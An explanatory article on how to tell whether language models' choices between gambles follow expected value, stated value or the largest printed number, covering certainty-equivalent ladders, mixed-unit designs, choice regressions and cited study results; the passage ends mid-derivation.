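# Whether AI models' risky choices follow expected value or the size of the numbers in the prompt

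## Expected value, stated value and printed numbers

Researchers who study how large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) handle risk usually give them short written choices between a sure amount and a gamble. A typical choice is $40 for sure against a 20% chance of $100 and an 80% chance of nothing. The gamble pays $20 on average, half the sure amount, so a chooser who cares only about the average takes the $40, while one who goes by the biggest number in the prompt takes the gamble because it mentions $100.

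A model that takes the $40 may have worked out the averages, or it may habitually take whatever is certain. It may also have averaged the numerals correctly but ignored that they stood for dollars, in which case it would give the same answer if they stood for something else. Experiments that try to distinguish these possibilities borrow most of their vocabulary from economics.

### Basic terms

A gamble is an option whose payoff depends on chance, and a list of its possible payoffs with their probabilities describes it completely. The expected value (EV) of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, write it as

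EV(A) = Σ pᵢ × xᵢ

where xᵢ is one of the payoffs of gamble A, pᵢ is its probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. For the gamble above this gives 0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $0 = $20. A sure $40 is the limiting case of a single payoff with probability 1, so its EV is $40. A risk-neutral chooser always takes the option with the higher EV and is indifferent when the two are equal.

Most people are not risk-neutral about large sums, partly because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. Expected utility theory accounts for this by replacing each payoff with its utility, a number for how much the payoff is worth to the chooser, and then averaging the utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes the theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". If utility is the square root of the dollar amount, $100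 has a utility of 10, and a 20% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2. A sure $4 also has a utility of 2, so this chooser would be just as happy with $4 as with the gamble.

That $4 is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a chooser values the same as the gamble. A chooser is risk-averse if their certainty equivalent is below the EV, since they give up some average payoff to avoid the uncertainty, and risk-seeking if it is above. The risk premium is the gap between the two as a share of the EV, here (4 − 20) / 20 = −80%. A negative premium means risk aversion under this formula, but economists often subtract the other way round, and a single paper can use both conventions.

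In expected utility theory the shape of the utility function is the only source of risk aversion, as Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, point out. Their own theory adds another source, which is that people do not take probabilities at face value. People often prefer a small chance of a large prize to a sure payment of its EV. One formula for this distortion, which Zhu and colleagues also use, is

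w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.6, a probability of 1% receives a weight of nearly 6%. A 1% chance of $1,000 has an EV of $10, but a chooser who weights probabilities this way and values every dollar equally treats it as worth about $58. That chooser would take the gamble over a sure $40, and so would one who just picks the option with the biggest number. A choice against EV is therefore weak evidence about how the chooser arrived at it. The choice could also result from a calculation error, and Zhu and colleagues raise the possibility that such errors explain most of people's departures from EV.

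*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes disliking risk from having no use for a huge sum. Either could lead someone to prefer a small certain sum to a small chance of a huge one. Economic models often represent both with one parameter. The distinction is even harder to draw for a language model, because it is unclear what use the model has for any sum.

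### Three hypotheses about how a model chooses

The crudest hypothesis, the size rule, is that the model chooses the option whose payoff has the largest printed number, whatever the probability or unit. A printed number is the numeral as it appears in the prompt, so "$100" and "100 cents" contain the same printed number.

Under the number-only expected value hypothesis, the model does the arithmetic correctly but uses only the printed numbers. It multiplies 100 by 0.2 and compares the result with 40, ignoring what the 100 and the 40 are amounts of.

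The remaining hypothesis is that models choose by stated value, which is what an outcome is worth according to the prompt, taking into account the unit and any conversion rate. Such a model may be cautious or bold, but it differs from models under the other hypotheses because its caution or boldness applies to stated value.

Number-only expected value (EV) and choice by stated value usually agree in ordinary money gambles, so the gap between them is easy to overlook. An example from Mikaelson and colleagues shows where they differ. The sure option gives 4 units of some good, and the gamble gives 10 units or none with equal probability. The gamble's EV, calculated from the printed numbers alone, is 5, which is higher than the sure 4. If both options are in dollars, a risk-neutral chooser therefore gambles.

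If the digits stay the same but the gamble pays in cents, the choice is between $4 for sure and an even chance of 10 cents or nothing. The gamble is worth 5 cents on average, so any sensible chooser takes the $4. A model that compares only the printed numbers would still gamble, because half of 10 is more than 4. This happens only when the gamble is in cents and the sure amount is in dollars. If the sure amount were 4 cents, both amounts would have shrunk by the same factor, and the gamble would still be the better bet on average.

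The numbers could also be doses of a medicine, in a prompt stating that one patient needs four doses to survive and that further doses have no use. The sure option saves the patient. The gamble saves the patient half the time and wastes six doses when it succeeds. The gamble still gives the higher average number of doses, which is correctly calculated as 5, but the relevant average is the number of patients saved, and that is higher for the sure option.

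| Sure option | Gamble | Size rule | Number-only expected value | Choice by stated value (risk-neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 20% chance of $100 | gamble | sure amount | sure amount |
| $4 | 50% chance of $10 | gamble | gamble | gamble |
| $4 | 50% chance of 10 cents | gamble | gamble | sure amount |
| 4 doses, all that one patient needs | 50% chance of 10 doses | gamble | gamble | sure amount |

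When a choice has only two options, at least two of the three hypotheses must predict the same answer, so an experiment needs several choices to tell all three apart.

The medicine example depends on what the prompt states about need. If it instead says that ten patients need one dose each, the sure option saves four people and the gamble saves five on average, so a risk-neutral chooser who goes by stated value gambles. If the prompt mentions a life-saving medicine but not how much is needed, either choice is defensible, and a researcher who marks the gamble as a mistake is relying on an assumption that the model never saw. This limits what an experiment can show when it changes only the name of the good. Number-only expected value is still a serious candidate explanation of models' choices, and Mikaelson and colleagues describe the choices of several leading models of 2026 in nearly these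 terms.

### Finding a certainty equivalent with a ladder

A single answer only bounds the certainty equivalent. Someone who takes $40 over the opening gamble has a certainty equivalent of $40 or less, which is compatible with strong risk aversion, risk neutrality or a fair amount of risk seeking. To narrow it down, experimenters hold the gamble fixed and vary the sure amount in steps. Most choosers gamble when the sure amount is low and take the sure amount when it is high, and their certainty equivalent lies where they switch.

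The idea comes from experiments on people. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave subjects a menu of paired lotteries and inferred how risk-averse each subject was from the point at which they switched to the riskier lottery. Other experiments locate the switch over several rounds. In a dataset reanalysed in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025), people compared gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with a table of sure amounts, and each round of choices narrowed the range that could contain the certainty equivalent.

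Mikaelson and colleagues use a ladder on language models. In their basic version the gamble pays 20 tokens or 0 tokens with equal probability, so its EV is 10. (The tokens are play money with no fixed worth.) The sure amount runs from 5 to 15 in steps of one, which makes eleven rungs, and the model faces each rung 50 times, because its answers to the same prompt can vary. The researchers record how often it takes the sure amount at each rung and fit an S-shaped curve to these shares:

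P(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x))

where x is the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%, which is x = −β₀/β₁.

A perfectly risk-neutral model can score 9.5, 10 or 10.5 on this ladder, depending on what it chooses when the two options have equal EV. In practice it will often score about 9.5. The gamble has the higher EV when the sure amount is 5 to 9 tokens, and the lower EV when it is 11 to 15. At 10 the options are equal, so EV does not settle the choice. A model that takes the sure amount at this tie gambles at 9 but not at 10, so its switch lies between those rungs. The usual convention is to take the midpoint, 9.5, as do the instructions for Millisecond's *Certainty Equivalent Procedure (CEP)*, a ready-made computer test for human subjects. By the same reasoning, a model that gambles at the tie scores 10.5, and one that splits its answers evenly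 scores 10.

Mikaelson and colleagues therefore treat a measured 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, they report a certainty equivalent of 9.50, with a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98. That interval covers almost the whole gap between the two rungs, so the choices show only that the switch happens somewhere in that gap. Most of the models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) took the sure amount at a tie more often than not.

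This problem also affects the risk premium. A score of 9.5 gives a premium of (9.5 − 10) / 10 = −5%, which looks like mild caution but reflects only the spacing between the sure amounts. Closer spacing shrinks the error. Mikaelson and colleagues also run a ladder in dollars with 41 sure amounts, spaced at 2.5% of the gamble's EV, where the same behavior at ties produces a premium of only −1.25%.

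A ladder yields a meaningful certainty equivalent only if the model switches once. If it takes the sure amount at 8, gambles at 9 and takes the sure amount again at 10, the fitted curve will still cross 50%, but the crossing doesn't reflect a preference. The ends of the ladder can be used to check whether the model followed the task. In the dollar version with an EV of $10, the gamble pays $5 or $15 and the lowest sure amount is $5, so the gamble never pays less than that sure amount. A model that takes the $5 has probably not followed the task. Mikaelson and colleagues exclude ladders with such answers from their pooled analysis, along with ladders on which the model switches back and forth.

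How a ladder is presented can also change the result. In *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found that people choose the risky option significantly more often when they see the choices together in a list than when they face one choice alone. So a certainty equivalent depends partly on the format, at least in people.

A model that follows the size rule would gamble on every rung of the token ladder, because the gamble's 20 is larger than the sure amounts, which only go up to 15. A score of 9.5 is therefore strong evidence against the size rule. But the ladder can't distinguish between the other two hypotheses, because a model that computes EV on bare numerals would score 9.5, and so would a risk-neutral model that values every token equally.

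### Why the difference matters for evaluation

Developers and outside testers want to know how a model will act when it handles someone's money or allocates a scarce good, and they often infer this from test questions of this sort. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a collection of test items for behavioural tendencies, includes an item that asks the model to maximise EV by choosing between a certain $100 and a 10% chance of $500. The correct answer is the $100, which a model that follows the size rule would not choose. The battery also includes two near-ties, and a model that follows the size rule cannot get both right, because a 50% chance of $199 is the wrong choice in one and a 50% chance of $201 is the right choice in the other.

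Number-only expected value passes all of these items because every amount is in dollars. The items may not require multiplication, since their wording includes the gamble's EV in brackets ("EV = $50"). The dollar prompts of Mikaelson and colleagues also print the gamble's EV. A model that sees this figure can answer correctly by picking the larger of two printed numbers.

Passing such a test does not show that the model would choose well if the prompt left out the expected value and changed the probability, if one payment were in cents, or if the amounts were doses and four were enough. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that answers to lottery questions may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

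## How to build gambles that separate the explanations

A choice problem can separate two explanations only if they predict different answers. Some of the most common designs fail this test for at least one pair of explanations, and researchers can identify the pair with simple arithmetic before testing any model.

### Even chances hide whether a chooser uses probability

Researchers like even-chance gambles because they are easy to describe. If a gamble pays a or b with equal probability, its EV is 0.5a + 0.5b, which is the average of the payoffs. A chooser who ignores the probabilities and averages the payoffs will therefore give the same answers as one who maximises EV.

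*The Priority Heuristic* (Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2006) lists this habit as "equiprobable", one of several simple rules for choosing between gambles. The rule fits some human data fairly well. It correctly predicted what most people chose in 10 of 14 well-known problems, and it was right 79% of the time in another set of 56.

The token ladder of Mikaelson and colleagues cannot distinguish a model that merely averages the gamble's two payoffs from a risk-neutral one, because both switch at the same point.

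Bets with a possible loss allow an even simpler shortcut. An even chance of winning G or losing L has an EV of (G − L)/2, which is positive exactly when G is larger than L, so a model can decide whether to accept the bet by comparing those two numbers. The shortcut can fail when the probabilities are unequal. A 20% chance of winning $30 with an 80% chance of losing $10 has an EV of $6 − $8 = −$2, although the gain is three times the loss.

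Experiments should therefore use probabilities well below and well above 50%, because someone who ignores probability will gamble too often when a win is unlikely and too rarely when it is likely. Take a sure $40 against a 20% chance of $100. The gamble's two payoffs, $100 and $0, average $50, so someone who ignores probability would choose the gamble, even though its EV is only $20. With a sure $30 against an 80% chance of $50, the payoffs average $25, so the same person would take the sure amount, even though the gamble's EV is $40.

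### A sure amount against a gamble

Even when the probabilities vary, a choice between a sure amount and a gamble in the same unit can't separate a model that follows the size rule from one that loves risk. Nobody has a reason to gamble unless the gamble's best payoff is larger than the sure amount. So whenever there is a real choice, the largest number in the prompt belongs to the gamble, and both models gamble every time.

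Changing the units breaks this tie. $40 and 4,000 cents are the same amount, but 4,000 is larger than the 100 in "$100". The table compares a sure $40 with a gamble on $100 at three different probabilities, first with both options in dollars and then with one in cents. The square-root column represents a risk-averse chooser who goes by stated value. For that chooser, the sure amount has a utility of √40, or about 6.3, and the gamble has an expected utility of 10 times the probability of winning.

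| Sure amount | Gamble | EV of stated value | Square-root utility | Size rule | Number-only EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 50% chance of $100 | gamble | sure | gamble | gamble |
| $40 | 40% chance of $100 | either | sure | gamble | either |
| $40 | 20% chance of $100 | sure | sure | gamble | sure |
| 4,000 cents | 50% chance of $100 | gamble | sure | sure | sure |
| 4,000 cents | 40% chance of $100 | either | sure | sure | sure |
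| 4,000 cents | 20% chance of $100 | sure | sure | sure | sure |
| $40 | 50% chance of 10,000 cents | gamble | sure | gamble | gamble |
| $40 | 40% chance of 10,000 cents | either | sure | gamble | gamble |
| $40 | 20% chance of 10,000 cents | sure | sure | gamble | gamble |

Three problems from the table are enough to tell these four choosers apart. Each offers a sure $40 or one of these gambles: a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $100, or a 20% chance of 10,000 cents. A risk-neutral chooser gambles only on the 50% chance. A chooser using number-only EV also gambles on the 10,000 cents, because 20% of 10,000 is 2,000, which is more than 40. A chooser following the size rule takes all three gambles, and one with square-root utility takes the $40 each time.

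A model that always gambles or never gambles would also fit one of these patterns, so the experiment needs two more problems. The first raises the chance of $100 to 80%. The square-root chooser then gambles, since 8 is more than 6.3, while a model that always takes certain money does not. The second offers a choice between 4,000 cents and a 20% chance of $100. A model that follows the size rule takes the cents, while one that always gambles does not.

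A choice between two gambles has no certain option. One gamble could be a 90% chance of $100 (an EV of $90) and the other a 10% chance of $500 (an EV of $50). EV and square-root utility both favour the first, the latter by 9 to about 2.2, but the size rule predicts the second. If the $500 is written as 50,000 cents, number-only EV also predicts the second, because 10% of 50,000 is 5,000, which is more than 90.

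This pair also has a weakness, because a chooser who just takes the higher probability gets it right. When each gamble has one prize and otherwise pays nothing, and neither gamble is better in both prize and probability, one has the larger prize and the other has the larger probability. Unless the EVs are tied, always choosing the larger prize or always choosing the larger probability will therefore give the right answer for any single pair. An experiment also needs pairs in which the larger prize has the higher EV, such as a 90% chance of $100 (EV $90) against a 40% chance of $500 (EV $200).

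Gamble pairs in a single unit also can't rule out a strong taste for risk. A chooser whose utility is the square of the dollar amount scores the 10% chance of $500 at 25,000 and the 90% chance of $100 at 9,000. If the $500 is cut to $200, this chooser switches to the $100, while the size rule still predicts the $200. But someone with an even stronger taste for risk would also choose the $200. Only mixed units can separate the size rule from every degree of risk seeking.

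### Multiplying payoffs and changing units

Rescaling, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, looks like a direct test of whether a model responds to the size of the numbers. Whether it is one depends on the utility function. Economists often use power utility,

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

where r measures risk aversion. Square-root utility is the case r = 0.5, apart from a constant factor that makes no difference to choices. Multiplying each payoff by k gives

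u(kx) = k^(1−r) × u(x)

so the expected utility of every option grows or shrinks by the same positive factor, k^(1−r). The ranking of the options can't change. (At r = 1 the formula gives way to the logarithm of x, and rescaling adds the same constant to every option.) The certainty equivalent grows in step with the payoffs, and the risk premium as a share of EV stays where it was.

Under exponential utility, u(x) = 1 − e^(−ax), multiplying every payoff by the same factor can change the choice, because the constant a fixes a dollar scale. Once a payoff is far above 1/a, raising it further adds almost no utility. Multiplying the payoffs can also change the choice under power utility if the chooser applies it to total wealth, w + x, instead of the payoff alone, because w stays the same.

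The table gives certainty equivalents for an even chance of a prize or nothing, with a = 0.01 for exponential utility and $100 of existing wealth in the last row.

| Chooser | Prize $10 (EV $5) | Prize $100 (EV $50) | Prize $1,000 (EV $500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility, payoffs alone | $2.50 | $25 | $250 |
| Exponential utility | $4.88 | $38 | $69 |
| Square-root utility, with $100 of wealth | $4.94 | $46 | $366 |

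Suppose the sure amount is always 40% of the prize. The exponential chooser gambles for $10 but takes the sure $40 over the chance of $100. The square-root chooser who already has $100 gambles for $10 and for $100, but takes the sure $400 over the chance of $1,000. Both respond to what the money is worth to them. Holt and Laury found that people also become more cautious as the stakes rise, in experiments with real payments.

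A language model that becomes more cautious as payoffs grow could be choosing as a person with limited savings would. This stake effect alone doesn't show that the model's choices depend on the size of the numerals rather than the values they represent. It is evidence against power utility over payoffs alone, but many other explanations remain.

An effect of changing only the units is harder to justify. Since 4,000 cents is $40, every utility function gives both the same value, regardless of the chooser's wealth or how the chooser weights probabilities. If a model's answer changes anyway, the cause must be how it handles the prompt. It may have failed to convert the cents, taken the odd mixture of units as a sign of a trick question, or reacted to the word "cents" or the comma in "4,000".

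Changing how the amounts are written can test some of these causes. Writing both sides in cents multiplies every printed number by 100, so the size rule and number-only EV both predict no change. If answers still shift, the model is reacting to the notation or responding nonlinearly to the printed numbers, as a chooser with exponential utility does to dollars. Writing "$40.00" instead of "$40" changes the notation without changing the number.

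### Unit changes in a cooperation game

The best-known experiment on changing units with people uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players separately decide whether to cooperate or defect. *Cognitive Constraints on How Economic Rewards Affect Cooperation* (Furlong and Opfer, 2009) used a version in which each player earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns $5 and the other gets nothing. According to Ohio State University's press release *Study: Sometimes 100 Cents Feels Like It's Worth More Than A Dollar* (2009), 48 students played 80 rounds, half of them with payoffs in dollars and half with the equivalent in cents.

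Kagel and Schley (2013), in *How economic rewards affect cooperation reconsidered*, reported that cooperation rose from less than 10% with dollars to around 30% with cents. To check that students didn't simply prefer one unit, Furlong and Opfer also compared changes in value with changes in numerals. Cooperation increased when the reward for mutual cooperation rose from 3 cents to 300 cents, but not when it rose from 3 cents to $3, which is the same increase in value.

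All the payoffs changed units together, so neither the size rule nor number-only EV would predict this result. The proposed explanation is that the brain represents numbers logarithmically and that players compare the reward for cooperating with the temptation to defect as a ratio. In dollars, the ratio is ln 3 / ln 5, or about 0.68. In cents, it is ln 300 / ln 500, or about 0.92. Defecting looks less tempting in cents because the ratio is closer to 1.

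This explanation depends on dividing one logarithm by the other. If players subtracted the logarithms, the unit would cancel, since ln 500 − ln 300 equals ln 5 − ln 3. Another objection, from Kagel and Schley, is that the same reasoning would predict more cooperation in dollars if players compared mutual cooperation with mutual defection.

Kagel and Schley also failed to reproduce the effect. In their first experiment, 114 students played the game for real money, because the original students had played for pretend money. One group's payoffs were 100 times larger in points, but each point was worth a hundredth as much. Cooperation was 57.8% with the large numbers and 65.4% with the small ones. This difference was in the opposite direction from the original effect and was not statistically significant.

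They then used the original software to repeat the original procedure, in which students play 80 rounds against a program that copies their previous move. Cooperation was higher when payoffs were in cents, both among paid students (64% against 56%) and unpaid ones (42% against 33%), but neither difference was significant. With only 99 people in four groups, this second experiment was too small to rule out a real effect. Still, the original finding is too uncertain to prove that people choose by the size of the numerals.

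Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had language models play a similar game with penalties to minimise instead of rewards. Each of five models played ten-round games against copies of itself, with all the penalties multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across the factors, while Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged only from 37% to 45%.

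Standard game theory predicts no change from rescaling, but Han and colleagues note that this assumes the printed penalties are everything the player cares about, already expressed as utilities, and that the player doesn't react to their numerical form. If a model treats the penalties as amounts with a curved utility, rescaling can legitimately change its choices. Rescaling also changes the notation, since penalties of 2 and 6 become 0.02 and 0.06 at the smallest factor. Many of the largest shifts occurred near this end of the scale, and the design can't separate the effect of small numbers from the effect of decimal points.

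### Measuring both influences at once

A model may respond partly to EV and partly to the largest number. A choice regression estimates both influences from many answers:

ln(P(A) / (1 − P(A))) = β₀ + β₁(EV_A − EV_B) + β₂(M_A − M_B)

Here P(A) is the probability that the model chooses option A, and M is an option's largest printed payoff. A model that chooses only by EV has a positive β₁ and a β₂ of zero, and one that follows the size rule has the reverse. The constant β₀ measures any fixed preference for the label A, if the experimenter varies which option gets that label.

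The estimates are useful only if the two differences are uncorrelated, or nearly so, across problems. In the token ladder, they are perfectly correlated. If the sure amount is s, the gamble's advantage is 10 − s in EV and 20 − s in largest payoff. Each token added to the sure amount lowers both by one, so the answers determine only the sum β₁ + β₂. The point where the model switches still provides evidence against the size rule, but a regression with a free constant discards that evidence.

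Even an imperfect correlation between the predictors makes the estimates less precise. In ordinary linear regression with two predictors, a correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is a reasonable guide here too. At a correlation of 0.9 the factor is about 5.3, so the experiment needs about five times as many answers to be as precise as one with uncorrelated predictors. Leaving one predictor out doesn't help, because the other's coefficient will then include part of its effect.

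Four problems are enough to show how to reduce the correlation to zero. Each pairs a 30% chance of $200 (EV $60) with a different alternative. The last three columns show which option each chooser takes.

| Alternative | EV difference | Largest-payoff difference | EV | Size rule | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of $300 | +$15 | +$100 | alternative | alternative | alternative |
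| 15% chance of $300 | −$15 | +$100 | 30% of $200 | alternative | 30% of $200 |
| 75% chance of $100 | +$15 | −$100 | alternative | 30% of $200 | alternative |
| 45% chance of $100 | −$15 | −$100 | 30% of $200 | 30% of $200 | alternative |

The option with the larger prize has the higher expected value in one case and the lower expected value in the other. The difference in prize size doesn't help predict the difference in expected value, or vice versa.

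β₂ can reflect a model's attitude to risk as well as the size rule. A risk-averse chooser tends to have a negative β₂, because larger prizes come with lower probabilities, and a risk-seeking one tends to have a positive β₂ even if it doesn't follow the size rule. An experimenter can separate risk attitude from the size rule by including problems with mixed units and entering the largest payoff twice, once as the printed number and once converted to dollars. A model that follows the size rule should respond only to the printed number.

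If a model's choices always follow EV, the regression has no finite best estimate of β₁, because a larger coefficient always fits a little better. Researchers can penalize large coefficients, or instead count how many answers agree with each rule.

### Rules that imitate utility

The square-root answers in the table also follow from a rule that involves no utilities and no multiplication. Brandstätter and colleagues proposed this rule, the priority heuristic, as an account of how people choose between gambles. For two gambles that each have two possible payoffs and no losses, it has three steps:

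1. Compare the worst payoffs. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest payoff in the problem, take the option with the better worst payoff.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of those worst payoffs. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the option whose worst payoff is less likely.
3. Otherwise, take the option with the larger best payoff.

(The heuristic rounds the "tenth" in the first step to a convenient number such as 10, 20 or 50.) In the problem with a 25% chance of $300, both worst payoffs are zero, and their probabilities are 75% and 70%. That 5-point gap is too small to settle the choice, so the heuristic picks the gamble with the larger prize. In the other three problems the gap is at least 15 points, so it picks the gamble with the more likely prize. Square-root utility gives the same four answers, so these problems can't be used to distinguish it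 from the heuristic.

The same thing happens in a choice between a sure $40 and any chance of $100. The worst payoffs are $40 and nothing, a gap well above $10, so the heuristic always predicts the sure amount. Setting the chance at 80% separates the heuristic from square-root utility, which predicts the gamble. The token ladder separates the heuristic from risk neutrality, since someone using the heuristic would take the sure amount on every rung.

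Rescaling by ten doesn't affect the heuristic's predictions either, because the threshold for payoffs rises in proportion. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* makes the broader point that a good fit to a utility function doesn't show that a chooser calculated utilities.

Across 260 problems from earlier research, Brandstätter and colleagues found that the priority heuristic correctly predicted 87% of majority choices, compared with 77% for Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory. But the heuristic's accuracy fell as the gambles' EVs moved apart, and theories that weigh payoffs against probabilities did better once one EV was more than about twice the other. For example, most people preferred a 74% chance of 88 to an 86% chance of 19, contrary to the heuristic's prediction. Brandstätter and colleagues accept this limit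 and present the heuristic as a model of difficult choices.

The main criticism is that the heuristic does badly when an experiment varies its steps independently. In *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, Fiedler (2010) gave 50 people 32 pairs of lotteries each. He set the gap between the worst payoffs at either a seventh or a fourteenth of the largest payoff, so that the heuristic should stop at its first step with the larger gap and continue with the smaller one. He also varied the gap between the worst-case probabilities and the overall chance of winning.

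With a gap of a seventh, people took the riskier lottery 61% of the time when the probabilities differed by 5 points and 88% of the time when they differed by 40, although the heuristic predicts that they take the safer one whatever the probabilities. Overall, the heuristic correctly predicted 52.6% of choices, barely better than chance, and only 52.9% among pairs with similar expected values. The participants largely agreed with one another, so random answering doesn't explain the failure.

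Johnson and colleagues (2008) found in *Process Models Deserve Process Data* that participants often looked back and forth between payoffs and the corresponding probabilities, which is hard to reconcile with a rule in which people consider one at a time.

The priority heuristic is therefore a doubtful account of how people choose, but it is still useful for checking an experiment's design. If it predicts the same answers as a utility function in every problem, the experiment can't show which one a language model resembles. Some experiments on people have had similar overlaps. In *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles*, the priority heuristic and a rule that compares the highest winning probabilities predicted the same choice in every problem.

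### Equal-EV pairs and dominance checks

If two options have the same EV, a consistent preference between them must come from something other than EV. Examples include a sure $40 against a 40% chance of $100, and an 80% chance of $50 against a 10% chance of $400. These pairs can reveal even weak tendencies, because the model loses nothing on average by following them.

Ties between a gamble and a sure amount can't show that a model departs from expected value, because a model that maximises expected value may take the sure amount at every tie, as on the token ladder. If the gamble is worth $40 on average, the experimenter can test the strength of the preference by changing the sure amount to $38 and $42. A model that still takes the sure amount at $38 gives up $2 on average, so its preference is more than a way of breaking ties.

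In a dominance check, one option has both the larger prize and the higher probability, such as an 80% chance of $100 against a 50% chance of $90. A model that picks the worse option probably misread the question or answered at random. But the size rule and choosing the higher probability also give the right answer, so passing the check is almost no evidence that a model can compute EV.

Shubatt and Yang (2024) explain in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* why these questions are easy for people. In their theory, comparisons are easiest when one option dominates and become harder as the chooser has to weigh more advantages against disadvantages. In one of their examples, a gamble pays $20 with a probability of 20% and otherwise $3.20, for an EV of $6.56. Comparing it with a 25% chance of $27 and otherwise $3 is easy, because the second gamble is better in nearly every respect. Comparing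 it with a sure $9 takes more thought, although both alternatives have an EV of $9.

In experiments, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves when they repeated the problems with the hardest tradeoffs than when they repeated those with the easiest. The theory also covers preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other.

Mixed units make a dominance check much more demanding. Consider a sure $40 against a 50% chance of 900 cents. The gamble pays at most $9, so no degree of risk seeking, level of wealth or distortion of the probabilities can justify choosing it. But the size rule predicts the gamble because 900 is more than 40, and number-only EV also predicts it because half of 900 is 450. If the chance falls to 1%, the size rule still predicts the gamble, but number-only EV predicts the sure amount because 1% of 900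 is 9, which is less than 40.

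## Choice experiments that vary expected value and payoff size

For *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg gave each of nine chat models about 2,700 choices between a gamble and a sure amount. They counted separately how often each model gambled when the gamble's expected value was higher than, lower than or equal to the sure amount.

### Even-chance gambles for small sums

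Every gamble had even odds, and the amounts ran from £0.20 to £12. Each model made 90 choices in each of 30 separate runs, with one choice per prompt. The choices came in three types, in equal numbers:

- an even chance of a win or nothing, against a smaller sure win
- an even chance of a loss or nothing, against a smaller sure loss
- an even chance of a win or a loss, against a sure £0

In about half the choices of the first two types, the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's EV, such as a sure £5 or £7 against a 50% chance of £12. The gamble came first in half of all choices, so a model that always picked the first option would gamble half the time.

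| Model | Gambled when the gamble's EV was higher | When it was lower | When the EVs were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| gpt-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| grok-4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| gemini-3-flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| kimi-k2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| claude-sonnet-4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| llama-3.1-70b | 73.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% |
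| llama-4-maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 10.8% |

The size rule predicts a gamble every time. It clearly fails for gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that almost never gambled when the gamble had the lower EV, and it fits most of the other models badly too. gpt-5-nano's gambling rates also rule out strongly curved utility. A chooser with square-root utility, for example, values an even chance of £12 at only £3 and would take a sure £5 instead.

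The main exception is gpt-4o-mini, an older model from 2024, which gambled in more than half of the choices where gambling had the lower EV. Its rates could mean that it followed EV in about 29% of choices and gambled in about three quarters of the rest. Random answers would have produced gambles in only half of the rest, so the model leaned towards gambling. This could reflect a partial size rule or a preference for risk, and these choices can't show which.

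Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, usually took the sure option even when it had the lower expected value. Every money-based model that Marks and Vollberg fitted to its choices did worse than assuming it gambled at a constant rate.

For eight of the nine models, some version of Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory fitted better than plain EV. For gpt-5-nano, this is weaker evidence of human-like risk attitudes than it seems, because most of the advantage comes from ties, where both options have the same EV. About a fifth of its choices were ties, and it took the sure option in 86% of them. The EV model doesn't favor either option at a tie, but the researchers counted it as predicting the gamble. This made the EV model wrong on about 18% of all gpt-5-nano's choices, which accounts for nearly all of the EV model's errors.

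Because all the odds were even, the models could also have used the shortcuts from the previous section. They could have compared the win with the loss in bets that had both, and averaged the gamble's payoffs in the other two types. All the amounts were in pounds, so the choices don't show whether the models followed number-only EV or stated value.

In a second experiment, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5 decided whether to buy a stock that was equally likely to rise by one percentage or fall by another. Comparing the gain with the loss was enough to identify the higher-EV option in every choice. Both models bought at least 99.9% of the time when buying had the higher EV and never when it had the lower EV. Kimi-k2.5 had been less accurate in the experiment with pounds, where two thirds of the choices needed more than this comparison. The difference is consistent with kimi-k2.5 using the comparison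 as a shortcut, but the story and the units also changed between the experiments.

Kimi-k2.5 also became much less accurate when each prompt repeated its earlier questions and answers. In the pound gambles, it then gambled 73.9% of the time when the EV was higher and 26.1% when it was lower. Gpt-5-nano's rates barely changed, at 98.3% and 0.5%. So how closely a model follows EV can depend on what else is in the prompt, even for the same kind of gamble.

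### What a regression could add

Marks and Vollberg did not include the largest payoff as an alternative to expected value in their choice models. Their published data could be used to compare the two, because they vary partly independently. A 50% chance of £12 has an expected value £1 lower than a sure £7, but its largest payoff is £5 higher. A 50% chance of £2 has an expected value £0.80 higher than a sure £0.20, and its largest payoff is only £1.80 higher.

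The even odds would make the result hard to interpret, however. Suppose the gamble offers an even chance of G or nothing, and the sure amount is S. The part of the regression that depends on the options is then

β₁(G/2 − S) + β₂(G − S) = (β₁/2 + β₂)G − (β₁ + β₂)S

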